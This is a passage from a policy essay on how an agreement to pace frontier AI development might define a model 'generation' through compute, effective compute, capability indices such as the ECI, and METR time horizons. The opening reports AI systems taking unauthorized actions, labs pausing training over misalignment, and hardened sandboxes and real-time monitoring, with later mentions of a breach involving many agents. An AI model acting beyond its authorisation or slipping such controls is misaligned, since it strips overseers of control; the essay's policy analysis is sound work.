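The incidents of 2026 also led companies to slow down at this later stage. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It kept its largest frontier reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer while it studied what Altman described to Heath as "various degrees of misalignment" (*Will Anthropic slow down?*, 2026). Anthropic paused some training environments, telling Axios that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the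 sealed-off computers in which models practise (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). An agreement that spaced out only pretraining runs would have required none of these pauses, and it would encourage laboratories to move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Spacing out new base models would eventually limit progress if pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and reinforcement learning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge reliably. Each base model would then have a ceiling on how much further training could improve it. This may be partly true, but nobody can determine that ceiling from the base model's training plan. Reliability also matters in its own right, because an agent that completes an attack on most attempts is much more dangerous than one that succeeds once in a thousand.

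The drafter could add that a sufficiently long reinforcement-learning run also starts a generation. This would close the gap, but "sufficiently long" needs a number, and the definition would then depend on the size of the run rather than on the model's ancestry.

### When small changes add up

Continuous updating makes the same difficulty more general. Suppose that a laboratory changes its model slightly every week. The argument that it never creates a new generation goes like this:

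1. The original model belongs to the first generation.
2. If a model belongs to the first generation, so does the same model after one small update.
3. Therefore, the model belongs to the first generation after any number of small updates.

The conclusion follows, but it is absurd if the final model can do things that nobody would have trusted the original to attempt. This is the paradox of the heap, an old puzzle in philosophy. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap.

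A rule can reject the paradox's middle premise by stipulating a line, without solving the paradox itself. The law does this with the age of majority. Nobody changes much on the night before their eighteenth birthday, but there has to be a legal cutoff, and this one works tolerably well. The line for a generation can be arbitrary in the same way, as long as everyone can tell which side a model is on.

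Saying that a "substantial" change makes a new model is too vague. Sun and colleagues discuss a proposal by Hacker and Holweg (2025) that classes minor fine-tuning as insubstantial and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial. They object, correctly, that this only moves the ambiguity to the word "substantial". The categories would also work badly in a pacing rule, because an ordinary product update can involve reinforcement learning. A numerical threshold would be clearer, but it needs a starting point from which to measure change.

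Suppose that each weekly update raises a model's capability score by 0.2 points, and that a gain of 8 points starts a new generation. If the rule compares each version with the one before, no update will ever start a new generation, whereas comparison with a fixed reference model would start one at the fortieth update. The reference model should therefore change only when a new generation begins. Otherwise, a company could avoid starting a new generation by releasing often.

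A fixed reference model also helps when training never ends. The laboratory can save a checkpoint every month, say, and compare it with the reference, so the rule can apply without a finished version.

Finally, the rule has to specify which quantity it adds up. Changes in capability can cancel out: if one update raises a score by three points and the next lowers it by three, the net change is zero even though the score has moved six points in total. The number of changed weights is a poor guide because a small adapter can alter behaviour a great deal, while a long run of minor corrections can alter it very little. Training compute is a practical measure because it only accumulates, and a laboratory can estimate how much the next training run will add before starting it.

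## Compute steps

Since training compute only accumulates, a drafter can treat it like the reading on an electricity meter, and begin a new generation each time the reading has grown by a fixed factor. Let C be the compute that went into a model, C₀ the compute that went into the reference model, and k the agreed factor. A new generation begins when

C ≥ k × C₀

and the model that crosses the line becomes the next reference.

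The rule uses a factor because a fixed amount of compute soon becomes insignificant as training runs grow. An extra 10²⁴ FLOP would have more than quadrupled the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but it adds only 1 percent to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

OpenAI's version numbers once followed a rule of this kind, at least roughly. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the company increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-number GPT up to GPT-4. Another hundredfold step would have meant about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

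### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 broke the pattern. Epoch AI thinks the model very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. If GPT-4.5 is the reference model, GPT-5 doesn't begin a new generation for any k above one, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

OpenAI had found that post-training was cheaper to scale than pretraining. Until about September 2024, laboratories typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates that these methods let a laboratory cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's example, a laboratory that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training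 can spend $20 million and $2 million instead. These figures are rough, and the saving depends on the benchmark.

GPT-5 was one of several such cases. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much, but didn't clearly outperform its rivals. A rule that started a new generation at three times GPT-4's compute would therefore have put Behemoth in a new generation and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 in GPT-4's.

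The total responds slowly because a new stage of training starts out small relative to pretraining. Suppose that pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes one, and post-training then grows tenfold every four months, one estimate that Epoch cites. After four months, post-training is ten times larger, but the total has risen only 9 percent, from 101 units to 110. After eight months the total is 200, and after a year it is 1,100. Total compute is therefore a poor measure while a new stage is small, but a much better one once that stage uses a lot of compute.

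Epoch expected post-training to reach that point soon and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The problem may therefore have been temporary, but it would return whenever somebody found another training stage that could be scaled up with little compute.

### Adjusting for efficiency

Effective compute is meant to solve this problem. It multiplies training compute by an efficiency factor:

E = C × A

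The factor A is 1 for the methods of a chosen baseline year. If newer methods reach the same result with a third of the compute, A is 3. A new generation then begins when E, rather than C, has grown by a factor of k.

Engineers can read C from a log, but they have to infer A from results. Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when the company tests and safeguards its models. It was roughly the compute that a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning. Anthropic proposed to track it through capabilities, for example through a model's loss on a test set, a score for how badly it predicts text. In outline, the method works like this:

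1. Train several models of increasing size with the old methods, and record the compute and loss of each.
2. Fit a curve through the results.
3. Measure the new model's loss, and find the compute at which the curve reaches the same value. That is E, and dividing it by C gives A.

Suppose that loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05). Quadrupling compute then multiplies the loss by 4^(−0.05), or about 0.93, so a 7 percent lower loss is equivalent to one fourfold step. Because the curve is so flat, misreading the loss by 1 percent changes E by about 22 percent. The curve also has to be extrapolated past the largest model trained with the old methods, because no company will pay to train a frontier model with outdated methods just to test the curve.

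The result also depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a plan to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and calls the method an open research question. Suppose a new training method improves coding as much as ten times more compute would, but science only as much as twice the compute. If the two count equally (on a logarithmic scale), E rises about 4.5-fold. If coding has a weight of only one quarter, E rises about threefold. If a new generation begins when E rises fourfold, the same model would start one under the first weighting but not the second.

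Effective compute is therefore a measurement of capability expressed in units of compute. It is more relevant to danger than a count of operations, but less convenient, because a laboratory can choose C before a run but can only forecast A.

GPT-5 is a borderline case even under this definition. In Epoch's illustration, spending falls to about a ninth, but the new methods raise E about tenfold, so E barely changes overall. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so its true E was probably higher, but whether it was four times higher would depend on the tests.

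### When laboratories promised to test again

AI policy first used effective compute as a trigger for safety tests. In their first safety frameworks, three laboratories each set the increase in effective compute, or step, after which they would retest a model for dangerous capabilities. The last column shows how many new tests each step would require while effective compute grew a hundredfold.

| Framework | Step that called for new tests | Tests in a hundredfold increase |
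|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× effective compute, and every 3 months | 3 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× effective compute | 6 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 2 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× effective compute, or 6 months of fine-tuning | 3 |

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI would first fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards.

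Anthropic chose its fourfold step together with a safety buffer. It aimed for its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a real concern. A model that fell just short of triggering one test could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. This reasoning is sound if the buffer can be measured. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

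Anthropic also lengthened the interval from three months to six. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and said the longer interval would avoid rushed work. A critic in the forum discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company now promised only to check "routinely" whether either limit had passed. The critic wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

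The most useful part of the revised policy for a drafter is its rule that each model be compared with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. Because this reference model stayed fixed between assessments, small updates could not add up to a large change without triggering a new assessment. Anthropic had no measure of how much fine-tuning, better prompting and better harnesses added, so it counted these improvements in calendar time. Six months of post-training therefore counted the same however much it improved the model.

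If OpenAI had used the same triggers with GPT-4.5 as the reference, GPT-5 might not have met either one. It came out a few weeks less than six months after GPT-4.5, and most of its improvement came from post-training, which Anthropic measured only by elapsed time.

Anthropic has since dropped the compute trigger. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For internal models, this analysis is due within 30 days of the company determining that a model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These rules cover unreleased models and improvements from any source, but outsiders can't calculate whether a difference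 counts as significant.

Anthropic still uses effective compute elsewhere in the same document, in its threshold for automated AI research. It would consider that threshold met if, among other conditions, the rate of progress doubled. In its example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold scaleup. Anthropic would compare this with the fastest progress it has seen over "at least three model generations", but it doesn't define a generation there.

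OpenAI also moved towards more frequent testing. In April 2025, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and so needed evaluations that were easier to repeat. In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the existing framework dated from 2023, and that OpenAI was applying tougher safeguards when scaling up post-training. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify Astra's hacking ability.

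### How much the efficiency estimate matters

Suppose that a laboratory doubles its training compute in eight months, and that a fourfold rise in effective compute begins a generation. If efficiency grows by a factor of g per year, then over eight months

E grows by 2 × g^(8/12)

The laboratory may or may not have crossed the line, depending on g.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Growth in E over eight months | New generation? | Time for E to grow fourfold |
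|---|---|---|---|
| None (1×) | 2.0× | No | 16 months |
| 3× | 4.2× | Yes | 7.8 months |
| 6× | 6.6× | Yes | 5.9 months |
| 50× | 27× | Yes | 3.4 months |

The break-even value is about 2.8. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a commonly cited estimate of threefold growth per year, taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. That is just above break-even, but Epoch AI has put the plausible range at 1× to 50× a year. The same chip purchases could therefore produce a new generation every 16 months or every 15 weeks.

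An average can also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A laboratory that made a discovery of that size would cross a fourfold line the next time it trained a model, without using any extra chips. An agreement could fix A at an assumed growth rate to make planning easier, but it would then miss this kind of discovery.

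Even with a perfect estimate of A, a fourfold step might not slow anyone down. Fourfold steps at least six months apart allow 16-fold growth a year. A laboratory growing ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, needs 7.6 months for each step, so the rule would never delay it. Halving its pace, so that one year's growth takes two years, would require about 15 months between steps.

### What goes into the count

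Someone has to decide which computations count toward C, which has so far been treated as a single known number. That decision can change which of two models has the larger C.

Reinforcement learning clearly belongs in the count, but the rule of thumb 6 × N × D undercounts it because the formula covers only training on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate its attempts, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. If the laboratory trains on one attempt in ten, each token it trains on takes six operations per weight for training and 20 for generation. Leaving out generation would then omit about three quarters of the run's compute.

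It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or to serving customers. OpenAI's spending on research compute then rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less. Counting experiments would probably reverse the order of the two models by compute.

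I would be wary of counting them, if only because the number would then measure a research budget. — 

Failed runs raise the same difficulty. An abandoned run contributes to a later model's weights only if engineers resume from one of its checkpoints or train on its outputs, and in those cases the rule should count it. Leaving out the rest creates a loophole, because a laboratory can call a large run a failure and keep what it learned. But counting every abandoned run would be worse, because if a scrapped run used up the laboratory's one permitted step for the year, the laboratory would have a reason to finish and keep a model that it should delete for misbehaving.

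The count should also exclude compute spent on monitoring a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If a rule counted that compute, laboratories that monitor their models more would reach the threshold sooner.

### A small model with a large teacher

Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model generated, causes the largest discrepancies. Suppose a laboratory's old flagship model has one trillion weights and took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The laboratory uses it to generate two trillion tokens of text, then trains a model with 20 billion weights on that text. The smaller model matches the flagship on the agreed tests.

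| What the count includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The student's training and the teacher's writing | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

The largest figure is more than 400 times the smallest. Generating the data takes about 17 times as much compute as training the student on it, so a drafter who counts only the student's training leaves out most of the new compute.

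The student performs as well as the teacher, so its effective compute, E, is also 10²⁶. Dividing E by the student's own training compute gives an efficiency factor of about 400. The factor is this high even though nobody has discovered a better way to train from scratch, because it includes whatever the student got from its teacher.

If the teacher is the reference model, the student doesn't begin a generation under any of these counts. That is the right result for a rule meant to space out steps of progress, since the highest capability has not changed. But the student needs only a fiftieth of the teacher's computation per generated token. Chips that could run 1,200 copies of the teacher, about the number of agents in the Hugging Face incident, could run roughly 60,000 copies of the student. Measures of training compute don't capture this change, so a rule meant to limit it needs a separate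 cap on cost or on the number of copies.

### Separate limits or a full history

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from superintelligence, drafted a treaty that sets absolute limits on compute. The treaty aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, which goes well beyond pacing, but a pacing agreement could set its limits in the same way. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough that some existing models exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

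The treaty also limits post-training separately, which helps catch long reinforcement-learning runs on old base models. R1's reasoning training took about 5 percent as much chip time as its base model. If operations scale with chip time, that is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, far too little to matter under a fourfold rule for total compute. A separate post-training limit of, say, 10²³ FLOP would catch it.

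A pacing agreement could apply the same idea to multiples, and begin a generation when compute for either pretraining or post-training has grown fourfold. At the rate Epoch cites, tenfold every four months, post-training alone would start a new generation about every ten weeks. Companies would also have a reason to relabel one stage as the other, and continued pretraining already makes the two hard to tell apart.

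Absolute limits also weaken as methods improve. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would in a little over four years match what a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better training methods as well, so that the treaty restrains both C and A. They would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. At typical speeds, 16 H100s would need around five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

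Neither limit accounts for the teacher's compute. In the example, the student's own training used 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so the student would fall in the range the treaty permits with approval.

The alternative is to count all the computation in a model's causal history, including the base model, any model that wrote some of the training data, the models that wrote data for those models, and so on. A company then couldn't hide a large model's contribution by passing it through a small one. The student's total would be 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's upper limit.

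This count needs a stopping point. One option is to exempt weights that start from random values and data that provably existed before a certain date, such as September 2021, when language models had written little of the text online. Newer web pages are a problem because any large collection of them contains text from many chatbots, and nobody can trace it all. The rule should also count each ancestor only once, even if it wrote data for both the pretraining and the post-training of another model.

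Counting a model's full causal history works better with absolute limits, such as the compute thresholds in some statutes, than with multiples. R1's reasoning training would add only 5 percent to its total, so a fourfold rule based on causal history would miss that training, as a rule based on total compute does. Separate limits catch the long reinforcement-learning run but miss the distilled model, while a causal-history count with an absolute limit does the reverse.

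The full history is also much harder to compile, because an evaluator would need records of where every dataset came from. If the teacher model belongs to a competitor, even an honest laboratory may be unable to calculate its total, since leading companies rarely publish how much compute they used.

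## Capability steps and their ambiguity

Nobody needs a model's history to test what it can do. A drafter can therefore ignore ancestry and compute, and define a generation as a set rise in measured capability. Let S be the score of a candidate model, S₀ the score of the reference model, and d the agreed step. A new generation begins when

S ≥ S₀ + d

and the model that crosses the line becomes the next reference.

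The score would come from a capability index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number per model. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), preferably with some private benchmarks to make it harder for companies to game.

### How the ECI turns many tests into one number

Models released several years apart are hard to compare because they are tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores stop differing. Researchers then write harder benchmarks and may never test the older models on them.

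Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams, and a statistical method called item response theory deals with it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the ECI uses this method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

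| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A 5-point gain, from 145 to 150, is therefore worth 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI.

A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. It uses only those scores, so a model's compute, age and maker have no direct effect on its ECI. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a best estimate and a 90 percent interval for its position relative to those two.

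Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes about half the time.

### Counting from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table lists every model that set a new record across all laboratories, according to Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, so its rounded score comes from a later edition of the index. The last two columns mark where a new generation begins if the rule measures from the last boundary.

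| Model | Released | ECI | Gain on previous record | 5-point step | 10-point step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.19 | | Reference | Reference |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.61 | 1.10 | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.00 | 1.20 | | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | New | New |
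| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | New | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | | New |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | New | |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | New | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | | |
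| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | | New |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | New | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 4.5 | New | |

A 5-point step gives six new generations and a 10-point step gives three. Astra only just reached the 166.71 needed to begin the sixth, and that comparison mixes two editions. Counting every record as a new generation would give 18. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at the top at about seven weeks.

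The size of the step has to suit the waiting time. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate a 5-point step should take about 130 days, and the last three took 126, 133 and 133 days. Requiring six months between 5-point steps would reduce progress to about 10 points a year, a slowdown of nearly 30 percent. Requiring six months between 10-point steps would allow 20 points a year, so it would not slow progress at the current rate.

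The choice of reference model matters even more. If the rule compared each record with the previous one, only o1-mini and o1 would have begun new generations, although the index rose 41 points in total. After o1, it rose 24 points in 12 steps, none larger than about 4.5 points, and the laboratories were not trying to evade a rule. The reference model therefore has to stay fixed until a new generation begins, for the same reason as with weekly updates.

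Moving the reference up to whichever model crosses the line has a smaller flaw, which is that a jump of any size counts as one step. o1-mini beat GPT-4 by 10.45 points, but that counts as a single 5-point step. The six steps in the table average 6.8 points each, so six months between them would allow nearly 14 points a year, about the current rate. A laboratory could exploit this by waiting to make one very large jump. The parties could prevent this by setting fixed boundaries every 5 points above GPT-4 (131.19, 136.19 and so on) and requiring six months for each one crossed. Models would have crossed eight of these boundaries, including two at once for o1-mini, and a double jump like that would require twelve months.

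Defining a generation by a capability step gives sensible results in several cases that caused problems for definitions based on lineage or compute. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points more than V3, although both came from the same base model. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 12.4 points more. Hammond's yardstick, the leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, is 7.75 points if GPT-5.6 means the Sol version. A small model that catches up with an old flagship doesn't begin a generation. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, came within a point of GPT-5 in March 2026, when the record was nine points higher. An unreleased model also counts if somebody tests it, and a model that is trained continuously can be tested every month.

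### Boundaries inside the margin of error

The uncertainty in a single model's score can be larger than the 5-point step. In an edition with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a 90 percent interval from 151.54 to 158.38, which is 6.8 points wide. The interval was 9.6 points wide in a mid-2026 edition and 3.8 points wide by September. Scores for newer models remained less certain, and Fable 5's interval in September was 6.4 points wide. A rule has to classify a model when it is new, which is when its score tends to be least certain.

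GPT-5.2 Pro was the closest call. It needed 155 points, five more than GPT-5, and scored 155.07, with an interval from 153.04 to 157.24. GPT-5 is one of the two models whose scores are fixed, so its score has no error, and the chance that GPT-5.2 Pro was really five points better is about even. In the mid-2026 edition of the index, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.72 and would have fallen short. Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, which can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. OpenAI could therefore have learned nine months after releasing GPT-5.2 Pro that the model had begun a new generation.

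A small error in one score can also move later boundaries. If o3-pro had scored 0.16 points higher, it would have begun the third new generation instead of GPT-5, and the fourth and fifth would have begun with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro rather than GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. In the December edition, o3-pro did cross the threshold. Both editions show four new generations by the end of 2025, but they share only one boundary, o1. Fixed rungs help here as well, because the position of each boundary doesn't depend on the score of the model that crossed the previous one.

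A drafter can choose which part of a model's score interval must cross the line to begin a generation. Requiring the lower end to cross favours developers, because it moves the boundary after GPT-5 from December 2025 to March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro came out. Using the upper end favours caution but can produce nonsense. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored six points less than GPT-5, but its interval extends to 157.77, so it would have begun a generation in September 2025. The best estimate is a reasonable choice for spacing out steps. For triggering tests, a smaller step is safer than relying on the upper end.

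The parties could also freeze the index by scoring every new model with the difficulties and slopes of one agreed edition. That would prevent retrospective changes, including to the fixed points of the scale, which Epoch AI says it may revisit. But a frozen set of tests eventually becomes too easy.

### When the tests become too easy

The formula predicts that, on a test that stays fixed, equal gains in ECI add less to the score as models approach 100 percent. A model with an ECI of 165 should score 98.4 percent on ARC-AGI, and one with 170 should score 99.4 percent. That 5-point step adds one percentage point, compared with 24 for the step from 145 to 150. A few mistakes in the answer key could hide a one-point difference.

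Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores, after adjustment, fall between 10 and 90 percent. This rule is statistically sensible, but it means that a model far too strong for the available tests gets no score. Parties to a pacing agreement that depended on the index would have to fund harder tests before they were needed. They would also have to run those tests on some older models, since Epoch can place a new benchmark on the scale only if its results overlap with the old ones.

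Models can also reach the maximum score on tests of dangerous abilities. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so its successors can't improve on that score. On the June–August 2026 version of the test, it scored only 39 percent. Regularly replacing the problems keeps a benchmark useful, but makes it harder to compare a new model with a reference model that was tested on the old version.

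### Which abilities count

A general index can miss a large gain in one dangerous ability. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten domains, and a new generation begins when it rises by five points. If a model gains 20 points in cybersecurity and none in the other nine domains, the index rises by only two points. Cybersecurity alone would have to rise by 50 points to start a new generation. The ECI gives more influence to more informative benchmarks instead of taking a simple average, but Epoch acknowledges in its FAQ that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain.

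Astra's gains were uneven in this way, although it also improved overall. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for Astra and 65.7 percent for Sol. Astra's odds of success, meaning successes per failure, were almost six times Sol's on SRE-Bench but only 1.4 times on OSWorld.

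Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, may be a capability step with visible consequences. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Between March and June, the ECI record rose by 3.9 points, less than one 5-point step. The comparison is rough because Epoch's list doesn't include Mythos Preview, and because the number of disclosures also depends on how many people are looking, and Anthropic's partners were using the model specifically to find such bugs. Still, the change was barely visible in a general index.

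One remedy is a separate index for each domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a method that keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index, then estimates each model's capability using only one domain's benchmarks. Epoch AI has also built a similar index for mathematics. An index based on fewer tests will usually be less certain, and the parties still have to choose the domains. The AI Futures Project suggests focusing on risky capabilities such as automating AI research, which makes sense if the agreement is meant to reduce risk.

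In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any such number can measure the size of an improvement. He argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount, as a degree does on a thermometer. Epoch claims only that equal gains on the ECI should be equally impressive in theory. If Lewis is right, nobody can say whether the rise from 126 to 131 was as large as the rise from 162 to 167. A pacing rule can still work, because the parties need a line they can agree on more than they need such a unit. But they shouldn't assume that a step harmless at 130 will also be harmless at 170.

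### Time horizons as a yardstick

METR's time horizon is measured in units of time, which are easier to understand than index points. To estimate a model's horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has the model attempt them. A new generation could begin whenever the horizon doubles.

A rule based on METR's time horizons can give a different answer from one based on the ECI. In the ECI edition with data to December 2025, Epoch scored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost equally, at 150.00 and 149.93. METR estimated their time horizons at 137 and 289 minutes. With GPT-5 as the reference, Opus 4.5 would have begun a new generation under a doubling rule but not under a 5-point ECI rule. The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 was also very uncertain, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, and its estimates for the two models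 became 214 and 320 minutes, which is not a doubling.

Long tasks are expensive to write and slow to time, so this measure also has an upper limit. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview had reached that limit by May 2026. In June, METR published three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. A rule based on time horizons would have needed to specify in advance which of the three counted. It would also need to set the success rate, since a model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones.

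### Unchanged weights in a better harness

The same model can get very different scores on the same test depending on the harness used. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model has in view while it works. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other companies' models.

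If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI and were the only test in the index, that difference would amount to about 30 points. The ECI combines many tests, so a better harness for one of them would have a much smaller effect, but a harness that helped with long tasks in general could raise many scores at once.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity, such as its architecture, weights and version, from its operational context, which includes tools, settings and how much computation or text the tester allows. A test score reflects both, so a rule that names only the model leaves the operational context unspecified.

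If the rule fixes the harness, unchanged weights keep the same score, apart from random variation, and never begin a generation. Scores are then comparable between laboratories, although a standard harness may badly understate what the model can do in its maker's own product. If the rule uses the best harness available, unchanged weights can begin a generation when someone, possibly an outside programmer, builds a better harness. A six-month gap makes little sense when an outsider does this, because the model already exists and the laboratory has taken no step that it could have delayed.

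A fixed harness is therefore better for spacing out steps. When the parties update it, they should retest the reference model with the new version, or they will mistake a better harness for a better model. For triggering tests, the best available harness is better, since an attacker would use it. If new software takes an old model past a danger threshold, the laboratory should assess the model again even though its generation hasn't changed.

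The count from GPT-4 to Astra nearly produced a case of this kind. OpenAI introduced o3-pro as a version of o3 that spends longer on each answer, so the two may well have the same weights. More computing time alone could have produced the extra 0.16 points that o3-pro needed.

### How hard the testers try

Even with a fixed harness, a score depends on elicitation, which is how testers draw out what a model can do. They can write better instructions, allow more attempts or fine-tune the model for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt and 68.7 percent within four attempts. If a danger threshold were 60 percent, whether Sol had crossed it would depend on how many attempts were allowed.

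In OpenAI's simulation of OSWorld 2.0, Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol roughly 75. A score without a time limit leaves out much of that improvement. Epoch's tables don't capture such differences either, because they list the same ECI for a model at every effort setting, as with GPT-5.2 at low, medium, high and extra-high.

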